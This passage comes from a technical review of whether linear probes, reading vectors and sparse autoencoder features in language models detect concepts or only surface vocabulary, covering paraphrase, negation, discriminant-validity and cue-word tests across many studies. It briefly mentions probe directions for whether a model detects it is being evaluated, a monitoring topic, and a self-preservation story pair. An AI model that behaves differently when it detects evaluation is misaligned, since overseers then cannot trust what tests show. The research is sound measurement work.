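| trust in government | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| legalism | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For eight of the ten pairs, the cosine stayed between 0.94 and 0.98. Scherbakov and colleagues take this as a sign that the vectors capture the concept and not only its characteristic vocabulary.

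The test rules out a vector that depends on a handful of words, but one that depends on hundreds of weakly associated words would also pass. If each of the 60 words appeared once in every fourth story, they would account for about 15 words in a 340-word story, and the rest of the text would be unchanged. To measure the remaining word cues, the researchers could run the words-only scorer again on the altered stories. If it still reached an AUC of 0.95, the high cosines would be weak evidence that the vectors capture meaning. If the AUC fell to 0.6 and the vectors barely changed, that would be strong evidence that they represent the concept.

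The table contains one hint in the paper's favour. Words alone hardly separate the self-preservation stories, yet their vector is about as stable as those for pairs that words separate perfectly. So even when vocabulary could separate a pair, we can't infer how much its vector relies on vocabulary.

Another analysis in the appendix measures where in a story the vectors respond. Early in Qwen, a token's score correlates with whether that word is typical of one side (0.36 near layer 1), but the correlation falls to 0.075 by the output. In the middle layers, the score is more closely related to the words that came before (a correlation of 0.44 at layer 22), and punctuation marks give a cleaner signal than content words. The score there reflects more than the appearance of a word like "sorry". It depends on something that has built up over the preceding text, which could be an understanding of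 the events or a tally of apologetic words.

### The same passages at different layers

A concept's direction can change between layers even when the passages stay the same. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, followed 17 concepts through 29 models, using matched sentences that do or don't express the concept. Henry divided each model's layers into regions around the points where the two kinds of sentence are furthest apart. For a concept's main region, the directions at the start and the end had an average cosine of 0.285 (ignoring sign), compared with the 0.970 that estimation noise alone would give. A word-masking result from one layer may therefore not apply to a probe at another.

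Henry also warns that the layer where a probe works best may just be the one where the sentences differ most in surface form. Removing the concept direction from the hidden states reduced the separation between the two kinds of sentence by 66.3 percent on average, compared with 0.07 percent for a random direction. Henry concludes that the direction is causal and not an artefact of projection. But this test, like steering, can't show whether the direction represents the concept or the vocabulary, since removing either could bring the two kinds of sentence closer together.

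### Putting the democracy probe and the civic vector side by side

The democracy probe and the civic reading vector come from very different procedures, so each is a useful check on the other. Neither paper reports scoring the same texts with both. Doing so would take little work, because Abdelwahab and colleagues have released their passages. The civic study used the chat version of Llama 3 8B, so a researcher would only need to train the democracy probe on that model, at the same layer.

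The civic vector could be used to score the democracy passages, excluding any that contain "civic". If it ranked the positive passages well above the negative ones, it would be responding to something other than the word "civic". A vector contrasting an unrelated adjective with "independent" should be tested the same way, in case the reference word produces the ranking. An AUC near 0.5 would mean that the civic vector doesn't track democracy as Abdelwahab and colleagues define it.

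The democracy probe could also score the 35 dilemmas from the civic study. It should score them low, since dilemmas about a quarrel between friends or undeserved credit have little to do with government. Ceresa and Ceresa interpret a low civic score on these texts as a lean towards independence. If the democracy score were low too, it would be at least as plausible that the texts are not about civic matters.

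A disagreement between the two would be harder to interpret, because the democracy definition describes a system of government and "civic" describes a person. The definition includes accountability to the people, so "accountable" may match it better than "civic" or "communal". On Llama 3, "accountable" scored high against "independent", while "communal" scored close to zero. If the democracy passages scored high along the "accountable" vector but not the "communal" one, whether the civic method appeared to detect democracy would depend on the adjective chosen.

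## Tests that keep the meaning and change the wording

Another way to test whether a probe depends on vocabulary is to keep the probe fixed and reword the texts it scores. A probe trained on passages about democracy should give new passages similar scores before and after someone rewrites them in plainer language. If the scores fall, the probe fails to detect the concept when the wording is unfamiliar. Most of these tests use truth as the concept, because rephrasing a fact doesn't make it false.

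A good result on reworded text means more when more of the wording has changed. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes for correct answers reached an AUC of 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions, a loss of 7.2 percent. But the rewording only added openings such as "In other words" and left the answer itself unchanged, so a probe that relied on the answer's vocabulary would probably have scored well too.

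Researchers can also reword the prompts used to build the probe. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, did this for directions meant to show whether a model detects that it is being evaluated. Directions built from different wordings had a cosine similarity of 0.37, compared with 0.9995 for directions built from the same wording and different tasks.

### Typos, odd word order and translation

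Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements in five ways. They added one to five typos, inserted stray punctuation, negated the statement (which reverses its label), reordered its words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated it into French or Spanish. The statements came from four datasets, including True-False, a set of simple facts, and MMLU, a set of exam questions that they paired with candidate answers.

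They tested ten models from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families in three ways: with a linear probe, with a small three-layer network, and by asking the model whether the statement was correct. For each altered dataset, they compared the AUC with the average perplexity, which measures how unusual a text is to a model. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × sum of log P(token given the earlier tokens))

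A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Haller and colleagues fitted a line through the results and used its slope to measure robustness. A slope of zero would mean unusual wording made no difference.

On the original True-False statements, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives slopes on this dataset for four models.

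| Model | Linear probe | Three-layer probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.69 | −0.68 | −0.70 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.08 |

The declines were often steeper on MMLU, where the linear probe's slope was −1.89 for Llama 3.1 8B and −3.35 for the 70B model. Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge depends on a superficial resemblance to their training text.

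The slopes are difficult to compare between models because the scale of perplexity or AUC must still affect them. The paper calls them standardised, but with one predictor a fully standardised slope equals the correlation and can't go below −1, and the steepest slope in the paper is −5.30. Suppose AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.75 for two models, while perplexity rises by 40 for one and by 20 for the other. The second model's slope is then twice as steep for the same loss. Larger models usually give text a lower perplexity, which may partly explain why the 70B model looks the least robust. Gemma may look robust for the opposite reason. Three of its linear-probe slopes on the harder datasets are also zero with a standard error of zero, which could mean that the probe never rose above chance.

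The decline also occurred on MMLU questions that the model answered correctly in their original wording. For Llama 3.1 8B, the three-layer probe's slope was −0.67 on these questions and −0.53 on the full set. Because Haller and colleagues checked the answers with the original wording, the result doesn't show that the probe fails on garbled questions that the model still answers correctly.

Some of the changes may also have altered the meaning, since a random typo can turn 1912 into 1812. Haller and colleagues left natural paraphrases for later work because they are hard to generate reliably, so their results are better evidence about the effects of noise and unusual syntax than about the effects of changing vocabulary.

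### A changed representation or a failed probe

If a probe scores lower on reworded text, the model may no longer distinguish true statements from false ones, or it may still distinguish them in a way the probe can't detect.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and false statements are always at (0, 0). True statements are at (1, 0) in their original wording and at (0, 1) after rewording. A probe that uses only the first number can't separate the reworded true statements from the false ones, but a new probe trained on the reworded statements can. If rewording instead moves the true statements to (0, 0), no probe can separate them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports a truth probe that failed while truth remained linearly recoverable, although the model's instructions caused that failure, not a paraphrase.

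Haller and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on each altered dataset, which is a good way to separate the two explanations. The decline persisted, and they interpret it as a change in the representation. But they chose the layer using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones. If a model needs more layers to process a garbled sentence, the information may have been available in a later layer.

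The 70B model's results give another reason for doubt, because its own answers declined much less steeply than either probe. The comparison is fair because the model and the perplexities are the same. The gap was similar on MMLU (−0.92 for the answers and −3.35 for the linear probe). The prompt for the answers included six examples, which may have helped, but the model could evidently still judge many statements that the probes got wrong. This argument doesn't apply to the 8B model, whose answers declined more steeply than the probes.

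### Medical questions in four styles

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested something closer to ordinary rewording. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, and paired each with one correct and one incorrect answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote each version in four styles: textbook, patient, clinical note and casual message. A linear probe trained on 400 of the questions in textbook style then scored the other 100 in all four styles.

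Across four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the average AUC was 0.775 in textbook style and 0.095 lower in the other three styles. The drop was largest for clinical notes, which use abbreviations and sentence fragments. It was similar, at 0.079, when a Gemini model rewrote the questions.

With the original wording, the probe scored only 0.275 above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the new wording removed about a third of that advantage. Mishra and colleagues still call the probe largely robust to style. They used the test questions to pick the best layer separately for each style. Other rules for choosing the layer gave losses between 0.080 and 0.160.

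Part of the loss came from the probe. When Mishra and colleagues trained it on a mixture of all four styles, its AUC on the three non-textbook styles rose by 0.061 on average, so the hidden states contained information that the textbook probe had missed. A mean-difference probe trained on the same textbook questions also did better on clinical notes, by 0.070. The new styles also affected the models themselves, since the probability they gave to "yes" when asked whether an answer was correct became less accurate, by 0.063 on average.

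Changing the source of the questions could lower the probe's score more than changing their style. The textbook probe lost 0.12 on medical questions from MMLU and 0.21 on MedMCQA, which uses Indian entrance exams. Rewriting MedMCQA questions in the format of MedQA didn't help (0.561 before and 0.559 after). Mishra and colleagues suspect that the cause is how exam writers construct wrong answers, but they reached this by ruling out other causes and haven't tested it. If they are right, the probe partly detects what a wrong answer in MedQA looks like, and a paraphrase test alone wouldn't reveal this because the rewritten questions keep the same wrong answers.

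*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports a much larger drop. Zolfaghari trained one copy of each of five models on correct answers and another on incorrect ones, then fitted probes to tell the copies apart. The AUC was at least 0.9997 on the original questions but close to chance on paraphrases. For four of the models, the same kind of probe had worked almost perfectly on MMLU questions about other subjects. It would be strange for a probe to work on new subjects but fail on paraphrases, so something else in the paraphrase test may have caused the drop. The probes also distinguished two versions of a model rather than true and false statements, so the result isn't direct evidence about truth.

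### Negation and contrast-consistent search

Negating a statement reverses its truth but keeps nearly all its words. According to Haller and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann found that truth probes trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones. Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the negated statements and found no loss in performance, which suggests that the information was present but the old probes couldn't detect it. Mishra and colleagues found the same problem with negation in medicine, where their probe systematically rejected correct sentences containing a negation.

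Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, studied negation with contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to train a probe without labels. CCS adds "Yes" to one copy of a statement and "No" to another. It then trains a linear probe on the two hidden states so that its outputs, *p*(yes) and *p*(no), behave like the probabilities of opposite claims. For each statement, the training minimises

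(*p*(yes) + *p*(no) − 1)² + min(*p*(yes), *p*(no))²

The first term makes the outputs add up to 1, and the second pushes the smaller one towards 0. Neither term depends on whether a statement is true. If the hidden states allow it, a probe can reach a loss of zero by giving *p*(yes) = 1 to every statement that contains "not" and *p*(yes) = 0 to every other statement.

Sadiekh and colleagues trained CCS probes on 16 models with pairs of safe and harmful statements about social groups. One dataset contained only negated pairs, such as a stereotype and the same sentence with "not". A second mixed negated pairs with separately written ones, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". A third repeated the negated pairs with "not" replaced by the meaningless string "ttt".

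They used two measures that should both be close to zero when the probe treats the statements in a pair as opposites:

polar consistency = ±½[(*p*(safe, yes) − *p*(harmful, no))² + (*p*(safe, no) − *p*(harmful, yes))²]

contradiction index = *p*(safe, yes) × *p*(harmful, yes) + *p*(safe, no) × *p*(harmful, no)

Polar consistency is negative if the probe's "Yes" outputs favor one statement and its "No" outputs favor the other. In one of the paper's examples, the safe statement has outputs of 0.92 for "Yes" and 0.08 for "No", and the harmful one has 0.11 and 0.89. This gives a polar consistency of 0.001 and a contradiction index of 0.17. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has nearly the same polar consistency, 0, but a contradiction index of 0.5.

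On the larger models, polar consistency differed by only 0.030 and the contradiction index by only 0.073 between the negated and the mixed dataset. Replacing "not" with "ttt" changed them by 0.274 and 0.322. Sadiekh and colleagues conclude that the probes are robust to rephrasing and sensitive to changes in meaning.

The evidence for robustness to rephrasing is weak because the comparison is between averages from two datasets, not two wordings of the same statement. The separately written pairs make different claims.

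One would expect the "ttt" result from any probe that uses "not", whether as a word or for its meaning. Without "not", the two statements in a pair are almost identical but have opposite labels. The negated dataset itself is a better test, because "not" appears in 52.8 percent of the harmful statements and 47.5 percent of the safe ones, so its presence predicts the label only 52.6 percent of the time.

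A word counter that gives "not" a fixed weight would also make errors. If "not" raises the score of "they are not dangerous" above that of "they are dangerous", it also raises the score of "they are not welcome" above that of "they are welcome". Even with the best weights and cut-off, the counter can label only three of these four sentences correctly. On the larger models, 28 percent of layers reached at least 75 percent accuracy across the negated and mixed datasets, so some layers may combine "not" with the rest of the sentence. But the median contradiction index for results with at least that accuracy was 0.41, not far below the 0.5 that a probe would get by always outputting 0.5.

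### Construct and discriminant validity

Psychologists face a similar problem when they use a questionnaire to measure an abstract quality, or construct, such as anxiety. Construct validity is the extent to which the evidence supports treating the score as a measure of the construct. Campbell and Fiske (1959) distinguished two kinds of evidence. Convergent evidence shows that different measures of the same construct agree. Discriminant evidence shows that a measure doesn't simply track another construct, so an anxiety questionnaire shouldn't give high scores to everyone who is merely tired.

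Synonym swaps and paraphrase tests can provide convergent evidence, which means that different wordings of a concept give similar probe results. They can't provide discriminant evidence that the probe measures that concept rather than something else, because the results may be similar due to a bias the wordings share, such as the formal tone of the adjectives used for "civic".

Accuracy can't provide it either. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows this with a target *T*, which the probe should measure, and a nuisance *N*, a different property that often accompanies it. Both are either 0 or 1. Consider a score that mixes the two:

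score = *T* + 0.6*N*

A text scores 1 or 1.6 if it has the target and 0 or 0.6 if it doesn't. Every text with the target scores higher than every text without it, so the AUC is 1. Yet changing only the nuisance moves the score by 0.6.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, demonstrated the problem in an image model. They trained a probe for each of 148 objects, such as a horse, and collected images that the probe wrongly classified as containing the object. They then trained a second probe using these mistakes as the positive examples and no images of the object. The second probe still recognised the object with 74 percent accuracy, compared with 81 percent for the first, and the two probes' directions had an average cosine of 0.62. Some of this similarity comes from the method, because training on the first probe's mistakes teaches the second to imitate it. But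 the second probe reached 74 percent accuracy without a single correct example, which is a good reason not to treat accuracy as proof that a probe has found its concept.

### Equally accurate probes with different sensitivities

Klein measured discriminant evidence directly by editing texts to change the nuisance and keep the target fixed. There were four main combinations:

- Service quality in restaurant reviews, with the reviewer's opinion of the food as the nuisance. People had written the edited reviews for an existing dataset.
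- Occupation in short biographies (surgeon or nurse), with gender as the nuisance. A language model swapped pronouns, gendered nouns and first names.
- Negative opinion in Amazon reviews, with negation as the nuisance. A language model replaced phrases, for example "doesn't work" with "fails".
- Negative opinion in the same reviews, with first-person wording as the nuisance. "Would recommend" became "I would recommend".

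Two language models judged whether each edit preserved the target, and Klein kept only the edits that both accepted. The share kept ranged from 41 percent of the restaurant edits to 93 percent of the gender edits. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, served as a control.

Klein fitted 70 standard probes for each combination on Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using several methods, settings and layers. In the main condition, the target and the nuisance agreed in 90 percent of the training texts. Nuisance sensitivity is the average change in a probe's score when an edit changes the nuisance, divided by the gap in score between texts with and without the target. A value of 0 means the edits have no average effect, and a value of 1 means that changing the nuisance moves the score as much as changing the target.

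The third column of the table gives the range of sensitivities among probes whose AUC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within 0.01. The last three columns give the sensitivity of probes chosen by different rules.

| Target / nuisance | Model | Equally accurate probes | Chosen by accuracy | Chosen on conflicting texts | Same rule, with erased probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| service / food | Qwen | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
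| service / food | Gemma | 0.25 to 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| occupation / gender | Qwen | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| occupation / gender | Gemma | 0.11 to 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| opinion / negation | Qwen | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| opinion / negation | Gemma | 0.02 to 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| opinion / first person | Qwen | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
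| opinion / first person | Gemma | 0.06 to 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

On Qwen, 65 of the 70 occupation probes were competitive, meaning they were as accurate as the best one, with an AUC of about 0.998. Changing only the person's gender moved the score 9 percent of the way from one occupation to the other for some of these probes and 42 percent for others. Placebo edits had little effect (a median of 0.01 to 0.06). Accuracy did not reliably predict which competitive probes were less sensitive, as its rank correlation with sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38.

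Convergent evidence didn't identify the better probes either. All the near-best restaurant probes responded almost fully to edits that changed the service (0.84 to 1.19), but their sensitivity to the food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

### Where the sensitivity comes from

The effect of the training data follows from the mean difference. Suppose good service moves the hidden state by an arrow *u* and good food by a perpendicular arrow *v* of the same length. If the two agree in a share ρ of the training reviews, the food is good in a share ρ of the reviews with good service and 1 − ρ of the others. The mean difference between the two groups is therefore

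*u* + (2ρ − 1)*v*

When ρ is 0.9, this is *u* + 0.8*v*, and the sensitivity to food is 0.8. Klein found a sensitivity of about 0.75 in a simulation of this kind. When ρ is 0.5, the second term is zero, and so is the sensitivity.

Real probes mostly followed this pattern. When ρ was 0.5, the average effect of the edits stayed within 0.08 of zero in the biographies and the Amazon reviews. First-person wording is about equally common in positive and negative reviews, but when the training data linked it to opinion, probes became at least as sensitive to it as to negation.

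Restaurant reviews were an exception, with sensitivities up to 0.28 on Qwen after balanced training. In these reviews, the directions for service and food overlapped, with cosines between 0.65 and 0.83. When the two arrows are equally long, a mean-difference probe trained on balanced data has a sensitivity equal to that cosine, so balancing the training texts can't remove the sensitivity. Logistic regression did better, with sensitivities of 0.13 on Qwen and 0.00 on Gemma for the probes that Klein chose by accuracy.

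A reading vector built from a concept word is the extreme case, because every concept prompt contains the word and no reference prompt does. If the word is the nuisance, ρ is 1 and the vector includes the word's full effect, as in the earlier two-number example.

### Choosing a better probe on development data

Klein also tested whether researchers can pick a less sensitive probe without making any edits. The best rule selected the probe with the highest AUC on development texts in which the target and the nuisance disagree, such as reviews with good service and bad food. Among the standard probes, this lowered sensitivity on average wherever the most accurate probe was noticeably sensitive, and the average drop in ordinary AUC was at most 0.012.

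Adding "erased" probes to the options helped more. These are fitted after estimating how the nuisance changes the hidden state and removing that part. The rule then picked an erased probe every time, and sensitivity fell for every combination and model, with an average drop in performance of at most 0.007. The restaurant probe on Qwen still had a sensitivity of 0.34, so choosing a better probe doesn't guarantee a good measurement.

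The exact sizes depend on the quality of the edits. Two other language models judged 12 to 22 percent of a sample of accepted negation edits to be wrong, often because the edits had changed the strength of the opinion. In the restaurant reviews, the sensitivities also depended on which edits the judges accepted. The new selection rule kept its advantage under every filter Klein tried.

The rule needs texts that have the target without the nuisance, or the nuisance without the target, and the civic study's training prompts include neither kind. The study could use passages about civic conduct that don't contain the word "civic", along with passages that use the word without the concept, to select the method and layer that rank the first group highest. Formality and approving tone would need separate tests.

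## Tests that keep the cue words and change the meaning

One way to test a probe is to put a concept's usual words into a text that lacks the concept and check whether the score rises. A paraphrase test does the reverse, removing the usual words and checking whether the probe still detects the concept. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with backtracking, which means giving up a plan and trying another. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" expresses backtracking without using the word "wait", which does appear in "Please wait by the entrance", where nobody is changing plans.

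If the score rises in the reverse test, the cue words are enough to trigger the probe, though it may also respond to meaning. A small rise can be reasonable, because in text where most uses of "wait" accompany a change of mind, the word is evidence of one. The size of the rise therefore matters, and the natural comparison is the rise that the concept itself produces.

### Sparse autoencoders

Much of the evidence on cue words comes from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list, often tens of thousands. Each direction is called a feature, and its weight is the feature's activation. Nobody specifies which concepts to look for. After training, a person or another language model reads the texts in which a feature is most active and gives it a label, such as "backtracking". The word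 is therefore chosen after the direction is found, whereas a reading vector starts from a chosen word. A feature's label can still be wrong, because the texts that activate the feature may share vocabulary as well as meaning.

### Inserting a feature's favourite words

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that other researchers might label "reasoning". They cut 1,000 texts containing step-by-step reasoning and 1,000 ordinary texts to 64 tokens each, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. They then ranked the features by Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' average activations divided by their pooled standard deviation, and kept the top 100. They repeated this for several models, layers and sets of reasoning texts.

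For each candidate feature, they found the tokens that activated it most in the reasoning texts, such as "wait" for a feature that detects "wait". They inserted three of these tokens, or a few short phrases, into 500 ordinary texts and compared the feature's activations with those in 500 texts without an insertion. They tried eight ways of doing this, such as putting the tokens at the start or spreading them through the text, and classified each feature by the largest of the eight effects.

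The table gives the percentage of candidates in each class, using mathematical reasoning as the source of candidates.

| Model and layer | Large effect (*d* at least 0.8) | Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | Small (0.2 to 0.5) | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | 63 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B, layer 19 | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
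| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 37 | 18 | 28 | 17 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 21 | 8 | 9 | 29 | 54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 2 | 18 | 36 | 44 |

Between 45 and 90 percent of the candidates responded to the inserted words in the 14 main combinations of model, layer and dataset. Gemma 2 had the lowest figure of any model, at 43 percent.

These totals include small effects. If activations followed a bell curve, a text with the insertion would have a higher activation than a text without it only 56 percent of the time at a *d* of 0.2, compared with 71 percent at a *d* of 0.8. In the main combinations, 23 to 66 percent of candidates show large effects, and at most 8 percent do on Gemma 2. Even the small effects are unlikely to be due to chance, because with 500 texts on each side the standard error of *d* is about 0.06.

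A bigger problem is that Ma and colleagues compared the altered texts only with texts that had no insertion, so part of the effect could come from any odd interruption. In the one combination where they broke the results down by method, putting the tokens at the very start of the text had the largest effect for 69.7 percent of features. They could have measured how much of this depends on the words chosen by inserting three unrelated words in the same place.

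It is also unclear how close the inserted words come to the effect of real reasoning. On Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, the mean activation was 416.5 in ordinary text, 549.8 with the insertion and 558.3 in reasoning text. Ma and colleagues describe the last two as parity. But the medians were 26.2, 68.5 and 144.2, so the insertion raised the median only about a third as much as reasoning text did. A few features with very large activations must therefore dominate the means.

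Ma and colleagues used middle and late layers because features there depend less on individual tokens, but this may not remove the influence of wording. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that input tokens became harder to identify with a linear probe around the middle of the network, but wording caused the most errors at about the same depth.

### Features that ignored the inserted words

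A feature that doesn't respond to a few inserted words may still detect a longer phrase or a style. Ma and colleagues therefore took up to 20 of the remaining features from each main combination, 248 in total, and used Gemini 3 Pro to search for counterexamples. Gemini first guessed what the feature detected, then wrote texts without reasoning that fitted the guess and reworded the reasoning texts that had activated the feature most. A text without reasoning counted as a false alarm if its activation was more than half the feature's maximum on the reasoning texts. A reworded text counted as a miss if its activation was less than 5% of that maximum. The search ended after three false alarms and three misses, or after ten rounds.

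None of the 248 features qualified as a reasoning feature, nor did any of another 117 on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. One of these features was active on problems about sharing sweets and bananas, and also on a text about setting an alarm clock, which included "I need to figure out which button changes the hour digit". It was inactive on Gemini's rewrite of the problem of dividing 17 sweets between two children, which removed the first person but still worked through the division. According to Gemini's analysis, the feature detects someone narrating their next steps.

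Some of the counterexamples are less convincing. Working out which button changes the hour is arguably simple reasoning. In another case, the original text was a plan for answering a question about the ethics of AI, and the rewrite only stated that the risks are greatest when developers collect data. This kept the subject but removed the planning, so a real reasoning feature might also have stopped activating.

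The search was also designed to find failures, so it doesn't estimate how often a feature goes wrong on ordinary text. A thorough enough search would find six mistakes in almost any detector. Running it on features with uncontroversial labels, such as one for French text, would show whether any feature can pass.

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features picked by contrast. They accept that some features may respond to both cue words and reasoning, and that a model may spread information about reasoning over many features.

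### Why sparsity can favour a cue word

They also offer a mathematical reason why an autoencoder might learn "wait" instead of reasoning. A common way to keep few features active is a penalty that, in the simplest case, shrinks every weight towards zero by a fixed amount *t*:

new size = max(old size − *t*, 0)

Suppose a cue word has the same effect in every text, so one direction is enough to represent it, and it adds 1 unit along that direction. Reasoning also adds a total length of about 1 unit, but spreads it over 100 directions, with a typical size of 0.1 along each and a sign that varies from text to text. If *t* is 0.2, the cue keeps 0.8 of its length, or 64 percent of its squared length. Most of the reasoning weights become zero, and if the weights are normally distributed, only about 1 percent of their squared length remains. With 25 directions instead of 100, each weight would typically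 be 0.2 and about 15 percent would remain.

A linear probe has no such penalty and could add up a hundred small contributions if they consistently had the same sign. In this model their signs vary and the reasoning part averages to zero across texts, so the mean difference between reasoning and ordinary texts would also contain only the cue. The model is deliberately simple, and whether real hidden states behave this way has to be tested.

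### Longer stretches of text

Wang and colleagues tried to make features less dependent on single words by changing the autoencoder's input. A standard, token-level autoencoder rebuilds the hidden state of one token at a time. Theirs start from the average hidden state over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens. Mean-Chunk rebuilds that average, Cross-Chunk predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk, and Joint-Chunk does both. They trained all three on Qwen3.5 9B, an open model from Alibaba, along with two token-level autoencoders, BatchTopK and Temporal. Temporal is also trained to give neighbouring tokens similar features.

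They measured two things:

- Cue-free recall is the share of texts detected when the concept is present and the cue words are gone.
- Cue-only rejection is the share of texts left undetected when the cue words are present and the concept is gone.

The concepts were backtracking, planning, causal mechanism, reasoning from an assumption, and induction (extending a pattern from examples). DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote 500 passages for each concept. Wang and colleagues used 400 per concept to pick one feature from each autoencoder, and set each feature's cut-off so that at most 5 percent of 208 unrelated documents exceeded it. DeepSeek then rewrote the remaining 100 in two ways. The cue-free version used new wording but kept the same kind of reasoning. The cue-only version kept the topic and certain telltale words but replaced the events, which removed the reasoning.

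For backtracking, Mean-Chunk detected 66 percent of cue-free examples, while the two token-level autoencoders each detected under 5 percent. The cut-off let through up to 5 percent of unrelated documents, so the token-level features did no better on cue-free backtracking than they might on unrelated text.

Wang and colleagues report that Mean-Chunk also rejects cue-only texts, and they combine the two measures, averaged over all five concepts, into one score:

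combined score = ½ × (cue-free recall + cue-only rejection)

A detector that ignored the text would score 50 percent however often it fired, because firing more often would raise recall and lower rejection by the same amount. By the same formula, a detector's firing rate on cue-only texts minus its firing rate on cue-free texts equals 100 minus twice the combined score.

| Autoencoder | Combined score (percent) | Firing rate on cue-only texts minus firing rate on cue-free texts (points) |
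|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 25.9 | 48.2 |
| BatchTopK | 46.6 | 6.8 |
| Joint-Chunk, three settings | 59.2 to 64.0 | −18.4 to −28.0 |

Temporal therefore fired on at least 48 percent of the texts that had the words without the reasoning. BatchTopK did worse on backtracking than on average. When Wang and colleagues averaged its activations over 128 tokens and reset the cut-off, its rejection rate for texts with only the cue words rose by 24 points, so it must have fired on at least 24 percent of them originally. The same change lowered its recall on the original backtracking passages by 31 points.

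The test is harder on the token-level autoencoders than on the others because the cue-only texts used the words that activated BatchTopK and Temporal, and the cue-free texts left those words out. Nobody searched for words that would mislead Mean-Chunk. Wang and colleagues describe the comparison as anchored to the baselines and defend it on the practical ground that someone searching for examples of reasoning wants to find the ones without obvious markers.

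Averaging over a chunk may also make a feature depend on other words instead of the cue words. A passage about a blocked road and a second route contains many mildly informative words, such as "blocked", "instead" and "another". A chunk feature could add them up without representing the change of plan. It would pass both tests, because the cue-free texts need such words to describe the events and the cue-only texts leave the events out. Wang and colleagues could check this by training a bag-of-words classifier on the same 400 passages and testing it on both rewrites.

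### A bag-of-words classifier on misleading requests

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, include that comparison in a study of requests to AI assistants. They trained linear probes to answer three questions about a request from the hidden state at the end of the prompt:

- Source: does the assistant have to fetch information from outside?
- Transformation: does it have to process the information, for example by calculating or comparing?
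- World effect: does the request change something, such as a booking?

Joint accuracy counts a request as correct only if all three answers are right, so guessing would give 12.5 percent.

Choo and colleagues trained the probes and three text-only classifiers on the same 1,600 requests, then tested them on 920 ordinary requests and on 220 whose wording suggests a wrong answer to one question. For example, one request mentions a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 cables, and asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests a live inventory, but the answer is already in the request. GPT-5 wrote these 220 requests, and Claude Sonnet 5 labelled them without seeing the intended answers. The researchers fixed the set before running any probe on it.

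| Method | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.02 | 60.45 | 33.57 |
| Bag of words and two-word phrases | 83.26 | 38.64 | 44.62 |
| Same, with short letter sequences | 85.98 | 35.91 | 50.07 |
| E5 sentence embeddings | 84.13 | 37.27 | 46.86 |

The probe loses more than a third of its accuracy when the wording points the wrong way, so it probably does not depend only on what a request means. But it still gets 133 of the 220 misleading requests right, compared with 85 for the bag-of-words classifier, and its lead grows from 11 points on ordinary requests to 22 on misleading ones. At least 48 of its correct answers are on requests that the classifier gets wrong, so it must use some information that the classifier lacks. Probes on three other models had joint accuracies of 58 to 62 percent on the misleading requests.

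Some of the extra information could be better knowledge of vocabulary. A bag-of-words classifier trained on 1,600 requests has never seen many of the words in the test, whereas Llama has learned which words they usually appear with. The E5 result makes vocabulary less likely to explain the whole gap, because E5 also learned about words from a large body of text and does no better than the bag of words.

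The misleading words also may not explain the whole drop, since requests written to be tricky may be unusual in other ways. Replacing the misleading phrase in each request with a neutral one would test this. For example, the "Current Stock" report could be renamed "Appendix B". If accuracy returned to 94 percent with the neutral phrases, the misleading ones would account for the errors.

The results also differ between the three questions. The table gives accuracy on each question separately, using only the misleading requests aimed at that question.

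| Question | Probe, ordinary requests | Probe, misleading requests | Bag of words, misleading requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 97.28 | 72.73 | 61.04 |
| Transformation | 97.28 | 67.14 | 44.29 |
| World effect | 99.24 | 97.26 | 79.45 |

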